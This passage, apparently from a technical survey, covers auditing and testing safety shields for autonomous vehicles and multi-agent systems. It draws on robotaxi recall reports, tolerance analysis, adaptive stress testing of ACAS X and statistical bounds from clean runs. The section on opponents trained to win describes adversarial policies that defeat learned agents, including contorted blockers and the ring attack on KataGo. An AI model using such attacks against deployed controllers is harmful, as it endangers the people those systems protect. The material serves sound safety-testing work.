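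Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with a pickup truck that was being towed in an unusual way. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching in that lane wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

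Waymo attributed the error to the pickup's persistent angle, which kept it out of line with the tow truck. The report does not give the predicted path. The second collision shows that a very rare situation can still cause repeated failures, because every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake. A warning from the first car might have protected the second if the first had detected its prediction error within minutes.

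The most recent of the three is a Zoox collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when another car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi might then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to avoid a collision when the car stayed put. The robotaxi in Las Vegas was empty, and nobody was hurt.

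Zoox found that the problem arose only above 40 mph. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so at lower speeds the vehicle presumably had room to correct the same error. This fits the timing condition in the last section, that detecting a mistake helps only if the vehicle can still respond. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles, then allowed them back on slower roads, where a wrong prediction did less harm, before the new software was ready.

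The table gives the remedy for each case, and where the error arose.

| Case | What the company changed | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn, 2022 | Suspended such turns and reduced the service area, then updated the software a month later | A safety feature that acted on a wrong prediction |
| Zoox, hard braking, 2024 | Introduced temporary measures the day after each collision, then updated the software in July and November | Braking in response to a collision wrongly expected, or too strongly for a nearby cyclist |
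| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Updated 300 vehicles within two days | Prediction |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Updated 444 vehicles between 20 December and 12 January | Prediction |
| Zoox, car in driveway, 2025 | Restricted speeds, then updated 270 vehicles within nine days | Prediction, and the path planned from it |

The last three reports do not describe a separate safety layer that checked the planned path against other actions the road user might take. If the vehicles had such a layer but it used the planner's prediction, it would have repeated the planner's error. A second check adds protection only if its model of the other agents can be right when the planner's is wrong.

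### Failures with other causes

Some accidents involving a surprising road user do not belong in this group. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which stopped and then tried to pull over. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* names the collision detection system as the component involved, so the fault was in detecting a collision that had already happened rather than in predicting what someone would do.

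The failure described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is harder to classify. Waymo's vehicles could stop for a school bus, then drive on while its stop signals were still active because the software judged that they might be holding it up. The software was wrong about whether the vehicles needed to move for the bus, but the report does not attribute the failure to a wrong prediction of the bus's movement.

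Several recalls from 2026 are unrelated to predicting other road users. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded lanes, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns motorway construction zones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* describes a vehicle that drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke.

### What the record leaves open

None of these cases involved a shield with a formally proved safety certificate, and there seems to be no public report of an accident that did. TCAS gives advice to pilots, and the recall reports on Cruise's safety feature mention no proof. The cases show that safety measures in service have relied on wrong expectations about others and that people have died as a result, but not whether a certified shield would have prevented the collisions. A shield whose model allowed for the bus braking could have kept a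 longer gap, while one built on Cruise's prediction would have made the same error despite its certificate.

These reports also don't establish how often such failures occur. Only the 2022 Cruise report gives a rate, of one such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Even if every turn counted equally, the true rate could be as high as one in 26,000 at 95% confidence. The turns also weren't a random sample of future traffic. The calculation assumes that events are independent, but the two Waymo collisions show that events involving the same software may not be.

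Recall counts are an even poorer guide, because whether and when a collision leads to a recall depends on the company's judgement and sometimes the regulator's. Cruise filed its 2022 recall after NHTSA suggested it, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022). Zoox told NHTSA that it did not consider its hard-braking problems a safety defect, and filed the recall almost a year after the collisions. Near misses, and occasions when a safety system worked, usually leave no such record.

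The evidence is also hard to transfer to teams of learning agents. The robotaxis met human drivers and riders, not other learned policies that had adapted to them in training. Policies trained together might be more predictable to one another, or they might all depend on the same mistaken assumption, as the two Waymo cars did. Engineers can look for shared errors with the stress tests described in a later section, but they first need to know which behaviours each shield's model leaves out. None of the recall reports lists those behaviours.

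## How can an auditor calculate which behaviours a certificate tolerates?

To list the behaviours a shield's model leaves out, an auditor has to work from the model and the proof. The certificate doesn't help because, as Tabuada points out in *A science of CPS robustness*, the guarantee may or may not hold once an assumption is false.

### Listing what the model assumes

The easiest audit is to list all the model's assumptions about other agents. Some are explicit, such as the assumption in Brorholt and colleagues' platoon that the car behind will not hit the shielded car. The rest are in the equations. Speeds have fixed limits, a car changes its acceleration only once a second, and each shield has access to its car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

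The model also implicitly assumes that no car ever joins the lane, because its state consists only of speeds and gaps and cannot represent a car merging from the side. Suppose a car 5 metres long merges into the middle of a 29-metre gap. The car behind now has a gap of 12 metres, but if both platoon cars were driving at the same speed, the model allowed the gap to shrink by at most 2 metres in that second.

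To find such omissions, the auditor can list each variable's range, how fast it can change and who can change it. The simulator's code needs the same check, because a line that caps an opponent's speed is an assumption about that opponent. The auditor then checks whether each assumption holds because of physics, a traffic rule or another agent's shield, or has nothing to support it.

The inventory should also list the changes that would make it out of date. Baheri and Wei let an owner replace the language model behind their shield without a new certificate, but only if the environment, the interface, the permissions, the chosen facts and the definition of harm stay the same. A change to any of these five is a reason to repeat the audit.

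#### Limits on other road users

For road vehicles, part of this inventory already has a standard form. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rule for following another car requires a gap of at least

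vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B.

Here v is the car's own speed, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, and b is the braking it guarantees afterwards. The car ahead has speed w, and B is the hardest braking by that car that the rule accounts for. Only the last term depends on the other driver's behaviour.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of ρ = 0.5 seconds, may accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at b = 5 m/s² or more. The front car is assumed to brake at no more than B = 8 m/s². The required gap is then about 29.4 metres. It rises to 34.4 metres if the front car can brake at 10 m/s², and to 54.4 metres if the front car hits something and stops dead. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a collision, but it prevents all collisions only if other road users follow the rules too.

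IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, specifies which assumptions about other road users a safety model for automated driving must include, such as how hard a car ahead may brake and how long another driver may take to respond. The standard leaves the numerical limits to the developer, so two compliant vehicles can be built on very different assumptions about other drivers.

An auditor can check such limits against recordings. If 10,000 independent cases of hard braking contain none above 8 m/s², at most about 3 in 10,000 such events exceed that limit, at 95% confidence. This supports a probability bound, but an absolute certificate also needs a physical reason, such as the grip of tyres. Limits on response times are harder to check because recordings show a driver's response time only when the driver has something to respond to.

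Listing the assumptions behind a certificate takes little more than careful reading. The list can reveal an assumption that nobody had written down, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow if that assumption were false.

### Computing the largest safe deviation

For finite models, an auditor can calculate the tolerated behaviours using tolerance analysis. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, define a system's robustness as the largest set of unexpected environment behaviours under which it still meets its requirement. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, describe deviations as moves added to the model. The system tolerates a set of added moves if it remains safe with its controller unchanged. Removing moves cannot make a safe system unsafe, because it was already safe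 under all the behaviour that remains.

The six-cell corridor can illustrate their algorithm. Suppose blue is parked in cell 2, and orange starts in cell 4 and moves at most one cell at a time. The certificate assumes that orange stays in cells 4 to 6, but the model also contains an entry for orange in cell 3, from which it can only stay or step back to cell 4.

1. Add the missing moves. Orange can now also step from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2.
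2. Combine this enlarged model with blue's controller and mark the unsafe states. The only one is orange in cell 2.
3. Find the states from which the original moves can never lead to a collision. These are orange in cells 3, 4, 5 and 6.
4. Go through every group of these states, and keep those that contain the starting state and that no original move leaves. Of the 15 possible groups, only {4, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6} qualify.
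5. For each group, delete the added moves that lead out of it. The larger group loses the step from 3 to 2 and keeps the step from 4 to 3. The smaller group loses the step from 4 to 3 and keeps the step from 3 to 2.
6. Discard any set of extra moves that is contained in another. Here both remain.

The larger group is the useful one. It allows orange to stray into cell 3, provided it goes no further. The smaller group allows orange to step from cell 3 into blue's cell, but only because orange never reaches cell 3. An auditor can't combine the groups into one list, because the two moves, each harmless alone, together cause a crash.

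The result also depends on how much freedom the shield gives its own agent. A shield that makes full use of another agent's promise tolerates few breaches of it. For example, if blue could drive into cell 3, orange's step from 4 to 3 might hit it, and only the useless answer would remain.

#### What the analysis has found

Meira-Góes and colleagues applied the method to a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients fatal overdoses. The other agent is the nurse at the keyboard, who is supposed to choose a beam, confirm the choice, wait and fire. If the nurse does this, both the Therac-25 and its predecessor, the Therac-20, pass an ordinary safety check.

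The Therac-20 and Therac-25 tolerate different operator behaviours, however. A nurse might choose the electron beam, go back with the arrow key and switch to X-rays. The Therac-20 tolerates this sequence because a hardware lock prevents it from firing until a protective filter is in place. The Therac-25 has no such lock and can fire too early. Meira-Góes and colleagues then changed the software in their Therac-25 model to block the keyboard until the filter had moved, which made the model as tolerant as the Therac-20. The Therac-25 accidents were already famous when they built the model, so the case is better evidence that the method can express such an error than that it would have found an unknown one.

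Zhang, Garlan and Kang found that a network protocol designed to cope with lost, duplicated and corrupted messages also tolerates acknowledgements that the receiver never sent. Their tool summarised the tolerated deviations in 107 short examples. The known faults explained 99 of them, and the other eight revealed this additional tolerance. They had expected a naive protocol to tolerate nothing, but it also tolerated corrupted messages, only because the safety rule was too weak. The rule required inputs and outputs to alternate, but did not require the message to be correct.

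The main difficulty is the amount of computation. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. Even this small system has 101 missing moves, which gives 2¹⁰¹ possible sets, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The algorithm of Meira-Góes and colleagues also takes exponential time in the worst case, but it finished each of their case studies in under five seconds by skipping redundant groups of states. Without this shortcut, it exceeded the five-minute limit on every system except a toy example.

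Shih and colleagues first shorten the list of deviations by asking a large language model which ones are physically possible. For the factory cell, the model proposed 18, and an exact check found that the controller tolerates 15 of them together. The controller doesn't tolerate a failed unloading, because it admits another part as if the first had left, and the buffer overflows. The check is sound, but it covers only the deviations that the language model proposes.

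Where positions and speeds vary continuously, an auditor can use a distance instead of the list of moves. *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) calculates how far the next state may fall outside its predicted range before the same controller could lose its guarantee. In the water-tank example, if the valve opens at 90 litres, the tank holds at most 96 litres three seconds later, which leaves 4 litres to spare. Opening it at 93 litres leaves 1 litre. Since the shield permits both, the certificate as a whole tolerates an error of less than 1 litre.

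*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) treats an exact calculation as intractable for learned controllers and uses simulation to search for the smallest deviation that causes a violation. The next section covers such searches.

All the finite-model versions are limited to adding moves between states that the model already contains. Meira-Góes and colleagues leave extra states to future work. In the platoon model, no set of added moves describes a car arriving from the next lane. An added move could imitate the effect, a sudden drop in the gap, but the auditor would know that this drop is plausible only if they had already thought of a car cutting in.

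### Widening the uncertainty until the certificate fails

When a certificate bounds the probability of a violation, the auditor can calculate how often an unmodelled action may occur. Suppose the largest acceptable violation probability is 0.01, the certified risk is 0.002 and a run lasts T = 100 steps. Model error may then add at most 0.008. The earlier bound limits this added risk to Tη/2, so η can be at most 0.00016. An unmodelled action with probability p contributes 2p to η, so its probability can be at most 0.00008 per step, or one in 12,500.

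To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the designer would need about 37,400 independent observations of the relevant situation with no such action. If the logs contain only 2,000 such observations, they do not support the certificate's margin.

In a sweep, the auditor keeps the shield fixed and widens the uncertainty sets a little at a time, recalculating the worst-case risk until it exceeds the limit. If each trial instead halves the remaining range, ten trials locate the breaking point to within a thousandth of the original range. A sweep often gives a higher tolerance than the formula because it accounts for when another agent can interfere. If interference is possible in only 20 of the 100 steps, the tolerable rate in those steps rises to one in 2,500.

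The auditor can also widen the sets for one situation at a time. More data would be most valuable for the situation where the least widening makes the certificate fail.

However, widening Baheri and Wei's sets is not enough, because at any width they give zero probability to outcomes the designer did not list. The auditor therefore has to add an "anything else" outcome, and the cautious choice is to count it as unsafe. The total risk in the example is then 1 − 0.998 × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which reaches 0.01 when p is about one in 12,400, almost the same threshold as before.

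In Baheri and Wei's grid experiment, the certified risk was 2.8 percentage points below the limit. With 16 steps per run, that margin allows an unlisted outcome about once in 570 steps.

For an absolute certificate, which has no probability to widen, an auditor can try a range of values for a physical limit instead. If a car in the RSS example always keeps a gap of 35 metres, the certificate holds as long as the car ahead cannot brake harder than about 10.3 m/s².

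A sweep requires one recalculation per trial, which takes little compute for any model small enough to have been certified. It produces a tolerable rate, but it can't show whether real agents stay below that rate or what the unlisted outcome might be.

### Removing one shield at a time

Certificates for teams also need a test of non-compliance. The auditor removes one agent's shield, lets that agent do anything the model allows, and checks which of the other agents are still provably safe. The unshielded agent's own safety doesn't count, since it can always choose to collide with something.

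With n shields there are n single failures and n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The table gives the numbers for the platoon's nine shielded cars. The last column is for an auditor who tries three replacements for each missing shield: a car that may do anything, one that brakes to a halt, and one that keeps repeating its last action.

| Shields that fail together | Cases with one replacement | Cases with three replacements |
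|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 27 |
| Two | 36 | 324 |
| Three | 84 | 2,268 |
| Any number from one to nine | 511 | 262,143 |

The auditor rarely has to test every combination of missing shields and replacement behaviours. An unrestricted car can also brake or repeat itself, so if the other cars are safe from it, they are safe from a car that does only one of those things. The two milder behaviours are worth testing only where the unrestricted car causes a failure. Similarly, a car that loses its guarantee when one shield is missing can't regain it when a second is missing too.

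For the platoon, the order of the promises further reduces the number of cases an auditor has to check. If the model includes sudden stops, the rearmost missing shield determines which certificates lapse. Removing the shields of cars 4 and 7 therefore has the same effect on the remaining cars as removing only car 4's, so the auditor can work out all 511 combinations of missing shields from the nine cases in which one shield is missing.

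This shortcut doesn't work for circular contracts, where an auditor may also need to test removing shields in pairs. Suppose either of two agents can hold a door open for a third. If the auditor removes one shield at a time, the other agent still holds the door, so the auditor discovers that the third agent can be trapped only by removing both. Agents that run the same software are also more likely to fail together than they would be if their failures were independent, so one test case should remove all the shields that share a version.

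Checking the complete system each time may be impossible, since Brorholt and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for even three cars. Local checks are more practical. Checking the eight remaining cars for each of nine single failures requires 72 checks. If each check took 6.5 seconds, the time needed to compute one of the original shields, all 72 would take about eight minutes.

This audit shows which cars depend on which others. But the unshielded car still keeps to the model's speed limits and stays in its lane, so the method only tests cases where a car breaks its commitments in ways the model's physics allows.

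### Testing the assumptions on logs

An auditor can also use logs to test the assumptions that history doesn't matter once the current state and action are known, and that it doesn't matter who is acting.

For the first, Baheri and Wei's check groups the logged cases of one state and action by the preceding state and compares outcomes between groups. Shuffling the group labels many times shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

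Looking further back weakens the test because it splits the same data into more groups. On their grid, 160 state-action pairs had enough data when it was grouped by the previous state alone, but none did when it was also grouped by the previous action.

The test is also much too coarse for the certificate. With a limit of 5% over ten steps, the formula allows an η of at most 0.01 in the file-system task, while chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.20 in the same data. Baheri and Wei accept that the test can refute a choice of facts but never certify one. They add that an engineer who revises the facts after a failed test needs separate logs for the new certificate.

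They do not test the second assumption. An auditor could test it for other drivers by comparing how they treat shielded and unshielded cars in the same situation. Suppose drivers push in front of an unshielded car in 2 of 1,000 encounters, and in front of a shielded car in 12 of 1,000. If the kind of car made no difference, a split at least this uneven would arise in about 1.3% of such comparisons. The auditor would have good reason to doubt a model fitted to how drivers behave around unshielded cars.

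The comparison is fair only if the encounters are alike. Shielded cars may drive on different roads or leave larger gaps, which would change other drivers' behaviour for reasons the model already includes. On a test track, the auditor can avoid this by assigning the shield at random. Splitting the logs by date is an easier check, because drivers who are learning to exploit the shield should push in more often in later months.

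Logs can also contain signs of behaviour that the model has no variable for, if that behaviour affects something the model records. A car that merges into the platoon appears in the log as a gap that falls by 17 metres in a second, and an auditor would find it by searching for changes that the model rules out. But a motorcycle riding between the lanes, as in one of the Zoox collisions, leaves the gaps unchanged, so a log of speeds and gaps would contain no sign of it until it hit a car. The auditor would need the original camera or radar recordings to know it was there.

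## Can testing find the agents that break a shield?

If an auditor cannot tell from the logs how a motorcycle between the lanes would affect the platoon, they can add one to a simulation. The test runs the finished software, policy and shield together, against other agents that the tester chooses. It can expose programming errors and false assumptions that a paper audit misses, but it can find model mismatch only if the simulated agents can do things that the shield's model gets wrong or leaves out.

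This condition is easy to break by accident. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the shield's model from the training environment. This prevents copying errors, but the shield and the simulator then share every assumption about the other agents. If the certificate is absolute, a test in that simulator can find only bugs, because the proof already covers every move the simulated agents can make.

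### Searching for a failure

Falsification is an automated search for a run in which the system violates its safety requirement. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain, it does not cover every possible run, so it can handle much larger systems than a proof can, but it generally cannot show that no failure exists. Their own method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the likeliest failure:

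1. The tester puts the system in a simulator with a probability model of everything that can disturb it, such as wind, sensor noise and the other agents' moves.
2. A reinforcement-learning program takes control of these disturbances and chooses them step by step.
3. Each step adds the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability to the program's score. These logarithms are negative for probabilities below 1, so an implausible move costs more than a plausible one.
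4. A run that ends in a violation earns a large bonus. Any other run loses points for its miss distance, which measures how far it stayed from a violation.
5. The program repeats the simulation many times and adjusts its choices to raise the score.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in a violation, the likeliest one scores highest.

In the corridor, suppose blue stands in cell 3 and orange starts in cell 5, where it steps left with probability 0.3 and stays put with probability 0.4. Once next to blue, orange steps into blue's cell with probability 0.0001. A collision earns a bonus of 100. If orange walks straight into blue, the score is 100 + ln 0.3 + ln 0.0001, or about 89.6. If it waits one step first, the score is about 88.7. If it waits one step and then stops beside blue, one cell short of a collision, the score is ln 0.4 + ln 0.3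 − 1, or about −3.1. Without the bonus, this harmless run would score higher than both collisions.

If the simulator gives orange's last step a probability of zero, as blue's model does, the search reports no failure however long it runs. The tester therefore has to allow some behaviour that the shield's model excludes and choose a probability for it. Tolerance analysis, described in the last section, can suggest which excluded moves to try first.

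The search works without access to the shield's code or internal state, so an auditor could use it to test a supplier's shield. Lee's team received its test system as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search can return to a promising point by replaying the seeds that led there.

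### Near-collisions in the air

That system was a prototype of ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it had a near-collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran 2,000 iterations of the search on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations per encounter, they found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling with the same computing time found none.

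The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the search then looked for the most harmful moves, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In several of the two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in height after the advisory but before the pilot reacted, so one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft.

The three-aircraft tests exposed a design problem that the developers already knew about. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. An auditor who tested only pairs of aircraft would have missed the problem.

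The simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. Until then they could do anything the traffic model allowed, including manoeuvring the wrong way, and ACAS X resolved most of those cases. But the search could not have found the failure at Überlingen, which had killed 71 people sixteen years earlier, because the possible disturbances did not include a pilot who keeps descending against the advice.

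A variant of the method gives two simulators the same seeds and looks for runs in which one system fails and the other does not. Across 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 runs in which ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. A tester could compare a shielded agent with an unshielded one in the same way to find crashes caused by the shield's intervention, as Zoox's hard braking caused one.

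### A pedestrian at a crossing

Engineers have since applied the method to ships, as in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), and to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The search controlled the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the noise in the car's sensors, and it found collisions in all three scenarios.

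In two of the three collisions, the pedestrian was to blame, for example by walking towards the car. Only the third revealed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues conclude that the search should count only collisions for which the car is responsible. For a shield, the definition of failure should match the certificate. If the certificate guarantees no collisions, a pedestrian who runs into the car is a valid counterexample.

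In the first scenario, a tree search needed about 491 million simulator steps, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning needed 800,000. In the scenario where the car was at fault, the network needed about 43% as many steps as the tree search by the figures Koren's team report, although they state that it always needed less than 1% as many.

The penalty for implausible behaviour can also make the search favour a violent swerve over a much more probable drift. The penalty was ln(1 + M) per step, where M measures how far the action lies from the expected one, in standard deviations. One action 10 standard deviations away receives a penalty of about 2.4, while ten actions 1 standard deviation away receive about 6.9 in total. Yet under the bell-shaped distribution that the team assumed for pedestrians, the single large deviation is far less likely than the ten small ones.

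More recent work improves the choice of tests. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that, across two driving systems, ranking simulated situations by forecast risk raised the failure rate by 129% over random testing. Random testing already finds failures in systems like these, so the ranking mainly saves time.

Testing only the most dangerous situation is not enough. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues, based on experiments with eight autopilots, that a system can pass a critical test and still fail a milder one. An absolute shield's proof covers both mild and severe cases within the shield's model, but testers have to try both kinds outside it.

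### Opponents trained to win

A tester can also drop the probability model and train an opponent simply to win. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. They kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, without access to the runner's neural network. After training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner, the new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker.

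The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and seeing it made the runner's policy choose bad movements. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1%, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Retraining the runner protected it against this blocker, but a new search found another that beat it by physically getting in its way.

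Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a similar weakness in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than humans (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their adversarial policies won more than 97% of games against KataGo without playing Go well. The main attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones whose vulnerability it estimates incorrectly.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

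- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The original opponent then never won, but further training brought its win rate back to 92%, for 8% of the computing cost of the defence.
- Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that beat the earlier opponents in nearly every game. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing budget, beat it in 81% of games when it looked ahead a moderate amount.
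- A program with a different type of neural network lost to the same kind of attack.

The defences helped against known attacks, and the nine-round program became harder to beat when it looked further ahead. But none of the three defences withstood a newly trained opponent.

#### What this means for a shielded policy

An absolute certificate covers every policy, as long as the model includes the opponent's moves and the shield's own view of the state is correct. Under those conditions, an opponent can't defeat the shield just by tricking a policy into proposing a dangerous action. The opponent may still be able to stop the agent from getting anything done.

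The Go results are more worrying when the shield is a neural network, such as a learned barrier function, because an opponent can then search for states in which that network is wrong. The results also suggest that testers should train a new opponent against the repaired system after each repair, since replaying the old attack tests only whether the repair stops that attack.

A successful attack is not always evidence of a fault, though. Gleave's team studied only games with a winner and a loser because even the best policy may be exploitable in collaborative tasks such as driving. In the corridor, orange can trap blue whatever blue does. To get useful information, a tester can first restrict the opponent to moves in the shield's model. Any successful attack on an absolute shield under that restriction means there is a bug. The tester can then relax one assumption at a time, for example by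 letting the other driver in the head-on example brake at 4 m/s² instead of 5.

### Recent tests of shields

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural safety filter for four-legged robots against an adversary whose only goal was to make them fail. They then trained the robots to play a touchdown game with the filter switched on. A robot violates safety if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

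In a simulated tournament against policies from eight other training methods, the robots finished 90.0% of games without a violation in the symmetric version and 87.9% in the version with an attacker and a defender. The paper's theorem assumes perfect filters and players who all keep to safe actions, but the learned filter was imperfect and some opponents had no filter. The tournament was a milder test than Gleave's because none of the opponents had trained against the finished robot.

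The result also depended on the policy behind the filter. In the symmetric game, adding the same filter to one rival policy raised its violation-free rate from 69.1% to 91.5%. In the attacker-defender game, adding it to another rival policy barely changed the rate, from 69.7% to 69.1%. A tester therefore has to repeat the test when the policy changes, unless the shield has a proof that covers every policy.

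Against a human opponent, the robot avoided violations in 8 of 10 trials as attacker and 9 of 10 as defender. This test is valuable because the human could improvise, but with so few trials, the true violation rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56% as attacker and 0.3% to 45% as defender.

Other 2026 tests are less directly about other agents' choices. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) bases a barrier function on how quickly a hostile aircraft could reach the shielded one. In long simulations, this barrier's collision rate was as low as half that of a distance-based one. Collisions still occurred, even though the calculation assumes a hostile pursuer. The calculation also assumes that the shielded aircraft holds its course, and a neural network only approximates the result in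 flight. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) adds noise and delay to a humanoid robot's perception and increases the number of obstacles to as many as 30. These attacks test the filter's perception of others rather than its model of what they will do.

### Partners from outside the training group

Agents that learn together develop shared habits. If every car in training passes on the right, no car ever meets one that passes on the left, and the test results look perfect as long as the test uses the same cars. Similarly, vehicles in the head-on example that have all learned to brake immediately never meet a partner that brakes late. Tseng and colleagues suspect a related problem in Go, where the program trains by playing against itself, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may give it little reason to explore unusual positions.

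Melting Pot, a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind, evaluates agents with partners they did not train with. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes how the agents first train in a simulated world. The tester then places some of them, the "focal population", among a "background population" of unfamiliar agents and measures how well they cope without further training. The simulated physical environment stays the same, so a drop in performance must come from the unfamiliar agents. The original version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 test scenarios. Developers also use the tests to compare training methods meant to produce more adaptable agents, as *RPM* (2022) does in six of the simulated worlds.

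Melting Pot tests how well agents perform with unfamiliar partners and has no safety certificates, but a tester can apply the same procedure to shields by counting violations instead of measuring reward. The easiest version mixes agents from separate training runs. Five independently trained teams give 20 ways to put one team's shielded agent among another team's partners. Agents from separate runs of the same program may still behave similarly, so partners that use other algorithms, older software or no shield add more variety.

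Wu (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, tested a barrier-function filter written for certain classes of robot in a simulated warehouse where the humans ignored the robots. The filter violated safety in 89% to 100% of episodes that included unfamiliar classes. According to Wu, such filters fail because they lack a constraint, overestimate braking ability or face constraints that cannot all hold at once. Wu proposes deriving the constraints for each new team from a formal description of the robot classes. This covers new classes and loads that someone has described, but an inaccurate description would again give the filter a wrong model.

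### How much do clean runs prove?

Suppose a shielded system completes n independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Baheri and Wei's file-system test had zero violations in 1,050 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.29% on the violation rate for that test's mix of controllers and tasks.

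A target of one violation in ten million runs requires about 30 million runs without a violation. If each run lasts a minute, that is 57 years of driving, or three weeks on a thousand simulators running in real time. If one run ends in a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the tester needs about 47 million runs in total. Tests this large are possible in simulation (one ACAS X data set contained 75 million encounters) but rarely with a new vehicle in the real world.

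Runs from an adversarial search do not count towards n, because each run depends on earlier results and the search is designed to find unusual behaviour.

The limit also applies only to the population the tester drew the partners from. Lee's team quote figures in which the same version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of 0.017% in one set of about 6 million simulated encounters and 1.9% in another set of 100,000. The rate differed by a factor of more than 100 because the encounters were different.

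Repeating a test with the same few partners makes the result look stronger than it is. Suppose a tester picks 20 partner policies at random from all those in service and runs the shielded agent a million times with each, without a violation. The 20 million runs test those 20 partners thoroughly, but with only 20 independent draws, up to 14% of the partners in service could still break the shield. To lower that limit to below 1%, the tester needs about 300 different partners.

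### Making rare behaviour common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous behaviour common in the simulator and then correcting for it. The tester draws the other agents' behaviour x from an artificial distribution q instead of the assumed real distribution p, and estimates the violation rate as

(1/n) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the runs that ended in a violation. The ratio is the same kind of weight that Kuipers and colleagues use to reuse old data under a new policy.

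Suppose a driver cuts in during one encounter in 100,000, and the shield fails in one cut-in out of ten. The true violation rate is one in a million, so ordinary sampling produces one violation per million runs on average. If the simulated driver cuts in half the time instead, each violation has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Ten thousand runs then contain about 500 violations, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 10,000, which is again one in a million. The estimate would usually be within 10% of the true rate.

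This statistical error can be small even if p is wrong. If drivers cut in once in a thousand encounters, the true violation rate is one in ten thousand, 100 times the estimate. The tester can correct this without new simulations by recalculating the weights, because the runs already show what happens after a cut-in. This is useful when drivers change their behaviour around shielded cars. But if the simulated driver never brakes suddenly after cutting in, recalculating the weights can't show what that manoeuvre would cause.

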